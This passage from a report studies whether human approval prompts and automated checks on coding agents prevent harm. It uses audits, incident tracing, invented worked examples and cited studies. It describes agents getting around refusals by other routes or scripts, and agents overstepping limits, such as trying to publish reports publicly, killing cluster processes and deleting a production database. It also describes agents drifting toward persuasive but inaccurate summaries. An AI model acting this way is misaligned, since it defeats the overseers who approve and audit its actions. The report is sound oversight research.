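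A team should split each person's trends, including approval rates, at the date that person changed mode. To compare behavior across the change, it can add an "ask" rule for one kind of action, such as `git push`, several weeks beforehand. The rule forces a prompt in both manual and auto mode, so the team can compare how often the same person refuses a push, and how quickly they answer, before and after the change. This comparison covers only pushes, and an agent could avoid the prompt by pushing through a script, because the rule matches the command as written.

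## Whether approvals prevented harm

A refusal prevents harm only if the action would have done damage and the agent doesn't reach the same result some other way, and an approval does harm only if something goes wrong afterwards. A log of approvals and refusals doesn't show either of these, so the team has to connect each decision to what happened next.

### Following an action to its effects

| Decision | What to look for | What this can miss |
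|---|---|---|
| Approved | Somebody later undid the action | Damage that nobody can undo |
| Approved | An incident that leads back to the action | Damage that nobody noticed |
| Refused | Damage when the team replays the action on a copy | Effects outside the copy |
| Refused | The same effect later, by another route | Effects after the team stops looking |

Suppose people approve 5,000 actions in a month, and somebody undoes 200 of them within 30 days. The team reads all 200 and finds that 12 did damage and the other 188 were undone because the developer changed their mind, so at least 12 approvals were harmful. Every approval needs the same follow-up period, or last week's approvals will look safer than last month's only because problems have had less time to appear.

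Some of the worst damage also never shows up as a reversal, because it can't be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 207 public reports in which an agent harmed someone's files or a researcher demonstrated how one could. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed later and 8% stayed unaware.

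*Shall We Approve?* tested letting an agent undo its own file changes after seeing their effects. The agent did so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. In another comparison, this arrangement left slightly more harm than having no approval step (21.2% against 19.7%), because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent. The paper promotes a rival system that judges actions before they take effect, but its point about leaks applies to any system that relies on undoing.

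A more thorough method is to save the system's state at several points. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studied agents that carried on after their code had failed partway through and might already have changed something. The researchers used AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, and saved its database before the failure, after it and at the end of the task. Annotators then recorded whether the agent later took a harmful action, meaning it made a change that the task didn't allow, and whether any violation remained at the end. These can differ because an agent may do damage and then repair it. A team could save the same three states around an approval prompt.

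Even with this evidence, the annotators agreed about harmful actions in only 169 of 200 cases. Their kappa was 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People who judge real sessions with less complete records will probably disagree more often.

To trace an incident, the team works backwards from the damage to the action that caused it, then to the decision that let the action run. *SWE-WhatIf* uses a similar order for recorded coding sessions. It tells the reader of a session to start with how it ended and what the user reverted or redid, then go through it one user message at a time. The reader also looks for actions whose bad effects appeared only later.

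Suppose a team traces 40 incidents in a year. In 22, the action ran automatically. In 9, somebody approved a prompt that didn't show the danger, and in 5, somebody approved a prompt that did. The other 4 left no record. More attentive reviewers could have prevented the 5 incidents where the prompt showed the danger. The 9 where it didn't needed better prompts, and the 22 automatic ones needed narrower allow-rules or a better automated check.

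This tracing depends on records of actions as well as code. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks, read the action log alongside the resulting code changes, and agree on who checks the effects of agents' actions.

### What refusals stopped

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode's automated check blocked inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The first two would have done damage immediately. A team should count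 the third separately, because it would have done damage only if somebody had later misused the role.

Anthropic also reports that since mid-May the check has denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers. It does not report how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

The team can find out what a refused action would have done by running it in a disposable copy of the environment, with invented data and a fake destination for anything the agent tries to send, then comparing the copy before and after. If the command deletes a folder that no backup contains, the refusal probably prevented a loss. If it deletes only temporary files, the refusal just interrupted the work. The result is less certain when the damage depends on something outside the copy, such as who can read a shared drive.

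### Whether a refusal holds

After a refusal, the agent often looks for another way to finish the task. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when Codex's automated reviewer denies a request, Codex receives an instruction to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of these cases, but they don't explain who judged the solutions acceptable. In their illustrative snapshot of 720 reviewed actions, the reviewer denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and asked the user after the other 3.

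After refusing an action, a user may not be able to tell whether the agent has found a safer route or a way around the refusal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, someone who refuses access to a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any step that needs the password.

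The team therefore has to judge a refusal by its effects. A search for the refused command would miss a different command that did the same thing. For each harmful request that somebody refused, the team should check whether the harmful effect happened anyway, using the saved states if it has them. Then:

share of harmful requests prevented = catch rate × share of those refusals that held

If reviewers refuse 50 of 100 harmful requests, the catch rate is 50%. But if the same harm then happens by another route in 8 of those 50 cases, the approval step prevented only 42% of the harm.

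Hospital logs can also overstate how often people heed warnings. Hospital software warns doctors about possible problems with a drug order, and doctors can override the warning and continue. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 warnings in a Seoul emergency department. In the log, doctors appeared to have heeded 182 of them. But many doctors had deleted the order and then issued it again, so the researchers counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. By that definition, doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182. The researchers had chosen warnings that doctors often overrode, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

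A team could apply a similar window to agents and count a refusal as reversed if the same effect occurs within two days, even in another session. It should separately record cases where the user ran the command themselves, because that may have been an informed decision.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic published a direct comparison of harm under manual approval and under its automated check. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

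One scale measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

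These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. To get the harm per session, the team has to multiply by the share of sessions that the pipeline flagged, which Anthropic doesn't give. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones:

| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |
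| Serious harm per session | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Manual approval now looks slightly safer, although the published percentages haven't changed. It looks safer whenever the pipeline flags automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 / 2.4). If the pipeline flagged both equally often, manual sessions would have 2.6 times as much harm. Automated sessions may be flagged more often because they run longer, or less often because the check stops dangerous actions early. Publishing the two flagging rates would answer much of this objection. The calculation also assumes that unflagged sessions contained no serious harm, which Anthropic could test by grading a random sample of them.

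The users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems, where harm of severity 7 is most likely. Suppose that, in either mode, 10% of flagged sessions that touch production contain serious harm, compared with 1% of other flagged sessions. If 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged automated sessions touched production, the rate of serious harm would be 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for automated ones, even though the mode made no difference.

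Some of the harm in the manual group may also have come from actions that an allow-rule let through without review. The 6.3% describes manual mode as people use it, not the results of reading each request.

Errors by the grading model could make the published gap too small or too large. If the model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both groups, the true figures would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a larger gap than the published one. But the errors may differ between groups. For example, the model might treat a user's Yes at a prompt as an explicit request, which would hide some of the harm in manual sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how it handled this, and it doesn't report the number of sessions. The gap would be far too large to be chance with 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, but with 100 in each it would be about 6 sessions against 2, which could be chance.

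The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, so the check probably reduces some kinds of harm. The August change of default could provide a better estimate because it moved many people to the new mode who hadn't chosen it. Enterprise accounts stayed opt-in at first, so Anthropic could measure how harm per session changed on the plans that switched and compare that with the change on Enterprise accounts over the same weeks.

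### What 290 public reports show

Public reports can show how approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 and then reviewed its labels.

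User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. At least 6 reports belong to both groups, since the counts add up to 111. Because the 80 involved no prompt, they are not cases of careless approval, but the researchers connect them to approval fatigue, since users who turn prompts off are often avoiding hundreds of them in a session.

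The classification has no category for users who approved a clearly dangerous command without reading it, possibly because such cases are rare, but people also have little reason to report their own carelessness. The study attributed more reports to the agent's software (218) and to the model (168) than to user review, and it counted many reports under more than one cause.

These counts don't give rates of harm, because nobody knows how many actions people approved or let run over the same period. Suppose the 31 reports are the harm that followed prompts, and the 80 are the harm from automatic approval. If nine in ten actions ran automatically, harm would be about 3.5 times as common per action after a prompt. If only half did, harm would be about 2.6 times as common per action under automatic approval.

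Reports also leave out the harm that approval prevented, since a user who refuses a dangerous deletion has no lost files to report. They probably undercount leaks that victims never notice, too. The cases of this kind came from security researchers and typically involved stolen passwords or similar secrets. The reports are also a poor basis for comparing products. The study includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but the difference may reflect the number of users or where each product's users post complaints.

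### Auditing a sample of approvals

Hospitals evaluate overrides of warnings by having experts grade a sample as appropriate or inappropriate. The most recent review of these studies is *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It covers 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact. Doctors overrode 79.8% of the warnings (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and experts judged between 3.2% and over 90% of the overrides inappropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate can therefore reflect good or very poor judgement, and so can a high approval rate.

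The override rate isn't directly comparable with an approval rate, because a drug warning appears only when the software detects a possible problem, while many approval prompts appear for routine commands. Overrides are more like approvals of requests that the software has marked as dangerous, but the audit method works for all approvals as well as overrides.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* audited the 62 primary care providers who overrode the most drug interaction warnings at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each, 496 in total, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Because the audit covered only the heaviest overriders, its results don't describe the average provider.

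Park and colleagues graded the warnings as well as the doctors' responses, so their results fit the same two-by-two table used for approval prompts. Only 28 of the 382 warnings were relevant to the patient, and doctors acted on 13 of them, a catch rate of 46%. Doctors also changed 8 orders that they should have left alone. The override rate was 92.9%, yet the reviewers judged 92.4% of the responses appropriate, because overriding was the right response to most of the warnings.

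An audit's quality depends on how consistently its experts grade. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the cases independently and settle disagreements by discussion. The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 on whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers drugs that can harm the kidneys, reported a kappa of 0.93 on 300 overrides. One researcher checked each patient's record against written criteria, an attending physician reviewed every case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers did not know how often each doctor overrode warnings. Focusing on one kind of danger may have made agreement easier.

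For agent approvals, graders should know the codebase and not have made the original decision. They see the prompt as the user saw it, the user's instructions and the relevant system state at the time. They don't see who answered, how quickly, or whether that person approved. They also don't see what happened afterwards, because knowing about any damage would make the danger seem more obvious than it was. For each request, they decide whether an informed, attentive user would have refused it and whether the prompt gave enough information to tell. They also need an "undecidable" option, which Park and colleagues used for 6 responses.

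Suppose people approved 20,000 requests in a quarter and refused 600. Labels assigned in advance mark 2,000 of the approved requests as risky and 18,000 as routine. The team grades 300 risky approvals, 100 routine approvals and all 600 refusals:

| Group | Graded | Should have been refused | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, approved | 300 | 24 (8%) | 160 of 2,000 |
| Routine, approved | 100 | 0 | 0 of 18,000 |
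| Refused | 600 | 60 (10%) | 60 of 600 |

By this estimate, reviewers faced 220 harmful requests and refused 60, a catch rate of 27%.

Although graders found no harmful approvals among the 100 routine cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, or 540 of the 18,000 routine approvals. The catch rate would then be only 8%. Grading 600 routine approvals and still finding none would lower the limit to about 0.5%, or 90 harmful approvals, and the catch rate would be at least 19%, leaving aside the uncertainty in the risky group. Grading mistakes matter just as much, since wrongly marking one of the 100 routine cases as harmful would add 180 harmful approvals to the estimate. At least two people should therefore check every routine approval that a grader marks as harmful.

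An inappropriate approval doesn't always do damage, and clinical research has much less evidence about damage than about decisions. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US evidence review, rates the evidence that medication software reduces errors as moderate and the evidence that it prevents harm from drugs as low. A team can use the methods described above to check what its own 24 inappropriate approvals led to. If 4 of them did damage, the team can estimate that about 27 of the quarter's 160 inappropriate approvals did too, although an estimate based on only 4 damaging cases is very uncertain.

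## Judging a deployment from all the signals together

Every signal described so far has an innocent explanation, but the explanations differ. Familiarity with a command can explain why a developer answers quickly, but not why the same developer approves a test prompt that uploads the password file. A team can therefore use one signal to rule out the innocent explanation of another, as long as it knows which signal to trust when they conflict.

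### The signals in order of strength

The table starts with the strongest evidence. The innocent explanations are for readings that suggest a consent ritual.

| Signal | Suggests protection | Suggests a consent ritual | Innocent explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Reviewers refuse most dangerous tests and few safe twins | Reviewers refuse few dangerous tests, or as many twins | Reviewers knew that nothing valuable was at stake | Run the tests in real projects and ask people why they approved |
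| Graded sample of real approvals | Graders would have refused very few | Graders would have refused many | Graders knew things the prompt didn't show | Have graders judge from the saved prompt text |
| Damage traced to approvals | Rare per approved action | Repeated, with the danger visible in the prompt | The agent took on riskier work | Compare the same kind of work over time |
| Refusals by risk | Much higher for risky requests | The same at every risk level | Users had asked for the risky actions, or the labels were wrong | Grade a sample of the risky approvals |
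| Trend in refusals | Refusals fall only where the agent has improved | Refusals fall everywhere, including on harder work | Better agent, different users or different prompts | Follow the same people on one type of request |
| Growth in automatic approval | Rules cover harmless actions | Broad rules follow long runs of instant approvals | The agent works in an isolated environment | Label the automatically approved actions by risk |
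| Approval latency | The same person slows down for risky requests | Equally short times for everything | The user followed the agent's work and had already read the command | Compare first and tenth sightings of a command |
| Approval rate | Almost nothing | Only a refusal rate below the share of harmful requests | Most requests are harmless | Estimate the share of harmful requests |

Test prompts and graded samples come first because they estimate the catch rate directly. Test prompts have known right answers, but they cover only the dangers the tester chose to include. A graded sample contains the dangers that really occurred, though it depends on the graders' judgment. If reviewers catch 80% of the tests and only 25% of the harmful requests in the graded sample, they have probably learned to recognise the tests, or the real dangers are harder to see.

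Damage traced to approved actions proves that those approvals failed, but it leaves out the failures nobody noticed. Comparing refusal rates across risk levels shows whether people treat dangerous-looking requests differently, but not how many harmful ones they catch.

Trends and latency can show that review has changed or didn't happen, but not that it worked. The approval rate comes last because it supports a conclusion only when harmful requests outnumber refusals.

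A weak signal is still useful for deciding where to look. Latency is available for every prompt from the first day, while collecting enough test results may take months. Rapid approvals of risky requests are a good reason to start testing, but they shouldn't outweigh a good test result.

### Two deployments that both approve 97%

Suppose a logistics firm and an insurer each use a coding agent, and the developers at each company answer a total of 10,000 prompts in a quarter. All the figures are invented, and the 10,000 doesn't include the test prompts.

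| | Logistics firm | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Median approval latency | 1.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Approvals faster than the reading floor | 55% | 4% |
| Latency on risky requests compared with routine ones, same person | 4.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Risky requests refused | 110 of 500 (22%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Routine requests refused | 190 of 9,500 (2.0%) | 284 of 9,500 (3.0%) |
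| Dangerous test prompts refused | 58 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Safe twins refused | 4 of 80 | 3 of 80 |
| Approved actions undone within 30 days | 150 | 60 |
| Undone actions that had done damage | 2 | 6 |
| Refusals that prevented harm | 24 of 300 | 2 of 300 |

The insurer looks better on median latency and number of reversals, since its developers take almost six times as long to answer and undo fewer than half as many actions. But its approval software disables the Yes button for eight seconds, and most answers arrive just after it becomes available. The delay puts nearly every answer above the reading floor, whether or not anyone read the request. Individual developers also take about as long to answer a request for a deletion as one for a test run.

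The refusals are the strongest evidence of whether developers review the agent's actions. The insurer's developers refuse risky and routine requests at almost the same rate, so their 300 refusals probably reflect preferences about how to do the work. The logistics firm's developers refuse risky requests eleven times as often as routine ones. They answer most prompts in a second or two because they recognise the requests, and they slow down on unusual ones.

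The test prompts support the same conclusion. The logistics firm's reviewers caught 72.5% of the dangerous tests (95% interval 62% to 81%) and refused 5% of the safe twins. The insurer's reviewers caught about 9% (95% interval 4% to 17%) and refused 4% of the twins. They refused 7 dangerous tests and 3 twins, a difference that could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that they can tell the two apart.

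Most of the logistics firm's 150 reversals were changes of mind, and only 2 followed damage. The insurer had 6 damaging approvals, but chance could produce that difference, so these counts would be weak evidence alone. They are, however, consistent with the tests. If the logistics firm refused 24 harmful requests and its catch rate is 72.5%, it received about 33 and approved 9. The insurer refused 2, so at a catch rate of 9% it received about 23 and approved 21. At both firms, roughly a quarter of the harmful approvals then did damage that somebody noticed.

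The insurer's approval step is a consent ritual. The logistics firm's is protective, but more so for some dangers than others. Suppose its developers refused 36 of 40 test deletions and 22 of 40 test leaks. The catch rate for leaks would be 55%, with an interval from 40% to 69%. The firm could rely on its reviewers to stop most deletions, but it would need another safeguard for leaks.

### A deployment the data cannot decide

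A start-up with four developers also approves 97% of its prompts, but it answered only 1,200 in the quarter. The developers refused 3 of 40 risky requests (7.5%) and 33 of 1,160 routine ones (2.8%). The confidence interval for the risky requests runs from about 3% to 20%, so the true refusal rate could be the same as for routine requests or about seven times as high.

The start-up's other measurements are also inconclusive. The developers took 1.3 times as long over risky requests, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from no difference to 1.7 times as long. They refused 2 of 6 test prompts, so the catch rate could be anywhere between 10% and 70%. No approval led to any known damage, but if 0.2% of the requests were harmful, there were only two or three of them. If a quarter of harmful approvals do noticeable damage, the start-up could have approved them all and still had a better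 than even chance of seeing no damage.

The start-up should record the result as undecided instead of choosing the more flattering reading. At six tests a quarter, it would need two and a half years to collect 60. It could instead give each developer a one-off session outside normal work, with 15 dangerous requests and 15 safe ones that closely resemble them. People catch more dangers when dangers are common, so the session would probably overstate the catch rate. A poor result would therefore be enough to conclude that the developers miss too many dangerous requests, but a good result would show only that they can recognise the dangers when they expect them.

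In the meantime, the decision depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If the agent works on a prototype with no customer data, the start-up can leave the prompts as they are and keep collecting results. If the agent can write to a production database, the start-up should restrict that access now, because it has no evidence that the people approving commands would stop a bad one.

### What auditors and regulators ask for

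Financial firms may eventually have to justify claims about human approval with this kind of evidence. Hsu and colleagues propose a signed record for each deployed agent that includes the agent's level of autonomy. At tier 2 of their scale, a person approves every material action and sees the specific resource it will affect. At tier 3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

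Under the proposal, a firm can't claim tier 2 just because its software requires approval. Its log has to show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows that reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent belongs in tier 3 whatever its settings. The evidence for tier 2 includes approval latency, edit rate, rejection rate, a sample of reviews graded for quality, and whether the prompt displayed the affected resource and the consequences. It also includes habituation tests, which are prompts that propose harmless but wrong actions.

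The list is sensible, but some items are more informative than others. The invented insurer takes nine seconds per approval and rejects 3% of requests, so it might pass those two measures. Only the habituation tests and the graded sample would expose it. The proposal, a working draft that MLCommons and university researchers circulated in September 2026, sets no thresholds. Hsu and colleagues say any thresholds need validating in the field. They also list as open questions which log patterns show careful review and whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

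Moving an agent from tier 2 to tier 3 doesn't solve the problem either, because safety at tier 3 depends on a person who can take over when the agent asks. Hsu and colleagues would test this by measuring, for instance, how quickly the person responds and gains competent control. Someone who approves by reflex may also respond badly to a request for help, so a firm that accepts the lower classification still has to run these tests.

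Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. If disagreement declines over time, or as the agent's operations become more complex, the cause may be reviewers giving in rather than the agent improving. Comparing by complexity makes the measure much more useful, because a better agent would also produce a decline over time, but it wouldn't explain why people object less to a fifty-step database migration than to a one-line fix. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest counting how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Current products' logs would capture this only if the team records which details a reviewer opened or what they asked the agent.

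*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines several measures that look similar to these signals but measure something else. One is human seconds spent per authorised action, which the paper treats as a burden to keep low. Another, escalation precision, is the share of requests sent to a person in which the review changed the outcome or "confirmed a required approval boundary". If company policy requires a person to approve every payment, each approved payment counts as a success, even if nobody read it. A firm could therefore improve both scores by approving faster. The paper's false-autonomy rate, the share of unauthorised actions that ran without going to a person, is more useful here because it covers actions that approval logs leave out.

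Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard it. The Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or reading time, and Hsu and colleagues note that it doesn't define a scale of autonomy either. Mitchell and colleagues say that governance frameworks in general barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

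These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside both groups. For a hiring agent, a log with some refusals would show that overseers could override the system, but a catch rate of 9% on visible dangers would make it hard to argue that the oversight was effective.

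### When the measures become targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to improve the number itself. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this applies to monitoring reviewers. Hsu and colleagues add that firms and vendors have their own incentive to classify agents favourably.

Forced delays are the simplest example. A company that worries about one-second approvals can disable the Yes button for eight seconds, as the invented insurer does, and its latency figures will improve immediately. But reviewers can spend the eight seconds looking at another window. The team can spot people waiting out the delay from a cluster of answers just after it ends, and from equal times on short and long prompts. A delay may still be worthwhile before a few dangerous actions, since it gives people a chance to reconsider, but the team can't use the forced wait as evidence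 of reading.

A quota for refusals does more damage. Suppose a manager who distrusts high approval rates requires everyone to refuse at least 5% of prompts. If a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts and only 2 are harmful, at least 48 of the 50 required refusals must block harmless work. The easiest prompts to refuse are trivial requests that the agent can repeat, so the reviewer could meet the quota and still approve both harmful requests. Checking whether each refusal was justified would reveal the problem, and so would a rush of refusals at the end of each month.

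Staff can also learn to recognise test prompts, especially if they share the details. The catch rate on tests then rises while results from the graded sample of real approvals stay the same. A team can check for this by adding tests of a new design. If reviewers catch 80% of the old tests and 20% of the new ones, they have learned to recognise the old ones. Hsu and colleagues propose hidden, regularly changed scenarios for comparing agents across firms, and the same precaution would work for testing people.

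The agent may adapt too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour such summaries, and the agent will get approval more easily without acting more safely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report measuring it in a deployed agent. A team can look for it by comparing a sample of the agent's descriptions with what the commands did. If the descriptions become less accurate while approvals rise, reviewers are partly responding to more persuasive descriptions.

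Pairing measures makes them harder to game. A reviewer who refuses everything unusual raises the catch rate but also refuses more safe twins. A forced delay raises the median latency but not the difference in latency between risky and routine requests. Hsu and colleagues also call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, which would give reviewers less reason to game the measures.

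### What an accepted prompt proves about responsibility

Suppose an agent publishes a file of customer records, and the log contains a developer's email address, a time and the decision "accept". This proves that somebody or something answered Yes from that developer's session, but not that the developer saw a warning, knew what the file contained, or could have found out from the prompt.

To hold the developer responsible for approving the leak, an investigator would need the text of the prompt and evidence that it revealed the danger. Hsu and colleagues include part of this in their definition of human approval, since at tier 2 the person must see the resource that the action will affect. If the prompt displayed only "Send report.csv", the log shows only that the person agreed to send a file. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the action was harmful because of the user's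 restriction and the file's contents, and that prompt would include neither.

Anthropic found that its automated check makes a similar mistake about consent. In most of the missed cases it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a user who said "Clean up the PR" had not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. An investigator who treats "accept" as consent to everything that followed makes the same error, and someone could lose their job as a result.

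An approval is also weak evidence about one person if most people would have given it. At the invented insurer, reviewers approve 91% of dangerous test prompts, so a developer who approved a real leak there did what nearly all their colleagues would have done. At the logistics firm, reviewers refuse 90% of dangerous deletions, so approving a plainly displayed one is better evidence of an individual lapse, though one in ten careful reviewers would have made the same mistake.

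Some harmful results don't depend on any single approval. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues found that agents sometimes did more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions. The log may then contain a valid approval or rule for every step, although nobody agreed to the overall result. Reviewers may also have an incentive to approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent not benefit from approving its output, but a developer with a deadline nearly always does.

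A log is more useful for assigning responsibility if it also includes the organisation's decisions. The record Hsu and colleagues propose has the names and signatures of both an accountable owner and whoever issued the claim. After an accident, an investigator could see who decided that human approval was an adequate safeguard and what evidence they had, as well as who pressed Yes.

### What to do after a bad verdict

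The remedy depends on why approval failed. If reviewers get too many prompts, the team should remove the ones that don't need a person. If reviewers can't see the danger, the team should change what the prompts show. If they see it and approve anyway, the team needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on their attention.

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, so the software can run it without asking and people see fewer prompts. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and reported that in its internal use sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%". At that rate, the invented insurer's 10,000 prompts would fall to 1,600. If all 23 harmful requests were still among them, their share would rise from 0.2% to 1.4%, which should make them easier to notice. The announcement doesn't say how many dangerous actions people caught before and after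 sandboxing.

Sandboxes also leave gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, hooks and connections to external tools run directly on the user's machine. An agent in any sandbox with network access can still leak data it can read. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. Removing approval prompts because of a sandbox is therefore harmless only if the agent can't access anything valuable from inside it.

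Adding prompts is the more intuitive response to a bad verdict, but it can backfire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first *C* requests and then tires:

reliability after *n* requests = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), for *n* greater than *C*

With *C* = 25, the reviewer loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request and catches only 20% of dangerous actions from the 65th request on. An automated guard scored 125 agent actions for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan varied the threshold and calculated the share of dangerous actions that ran, either because the guard never sent them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

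| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every request to people was worse in all three cases, because routine requests used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. The earlier formula for the share of harmful actions refused can give the same result. If a guard sends 70% of the harmful actions to people who catch half of them, people refuse 35% of all harmful actions. If it sends all of them and the extra prompts lower the catch rate to 30%, people refuse 30%.

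Turan says this result comes from the model's assumptions, not from observing real people. The model's reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, and two thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, many more than in ordinary work. The percentages in the table shouldn't guide anyone's settings. The direction of the effect is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but nobody has measured the point at which another prompt does more harm than good.

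Clearer prompts help when the danger is hidden, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed, but they take longer to read. The volunteers needed about 35 seconds per prompt. At that rate, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day would spend nearly two hours on them. If a sandbox first removed 84% of them, the remaining 32 would take about 19 minutes. Making prompts both fewer and clearer therefore works better than doing either alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* similarly concludes from its user reports that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

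Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. This would give people a reason to approve a recoverable edit quickly and to pause before approving a permanent deletion. The proposal is untested, and a label that wrongly marked an action as reversible could make people less careful.

A third option is to let an automated check decide. Auto mode's check missed 17% of the 52 real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, but with so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude dangers that nobody noticed. The check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

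The check runs in two stages, which trade off missed dangers against false alarms. The first stage, a fast filter, missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions on its own but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocks. It cut false alarms to 0.4% but also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

The check does much worse when it isn't clear what the user authorised, as in the tasks that Ji and colleagues built. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of their study, auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). The check examined only 160 of the 253 actions and missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones among them. That works out at 64 misses, so the other 51 were actions it doesn't examine, such as file edits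 inside the project. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous cases on purpose.

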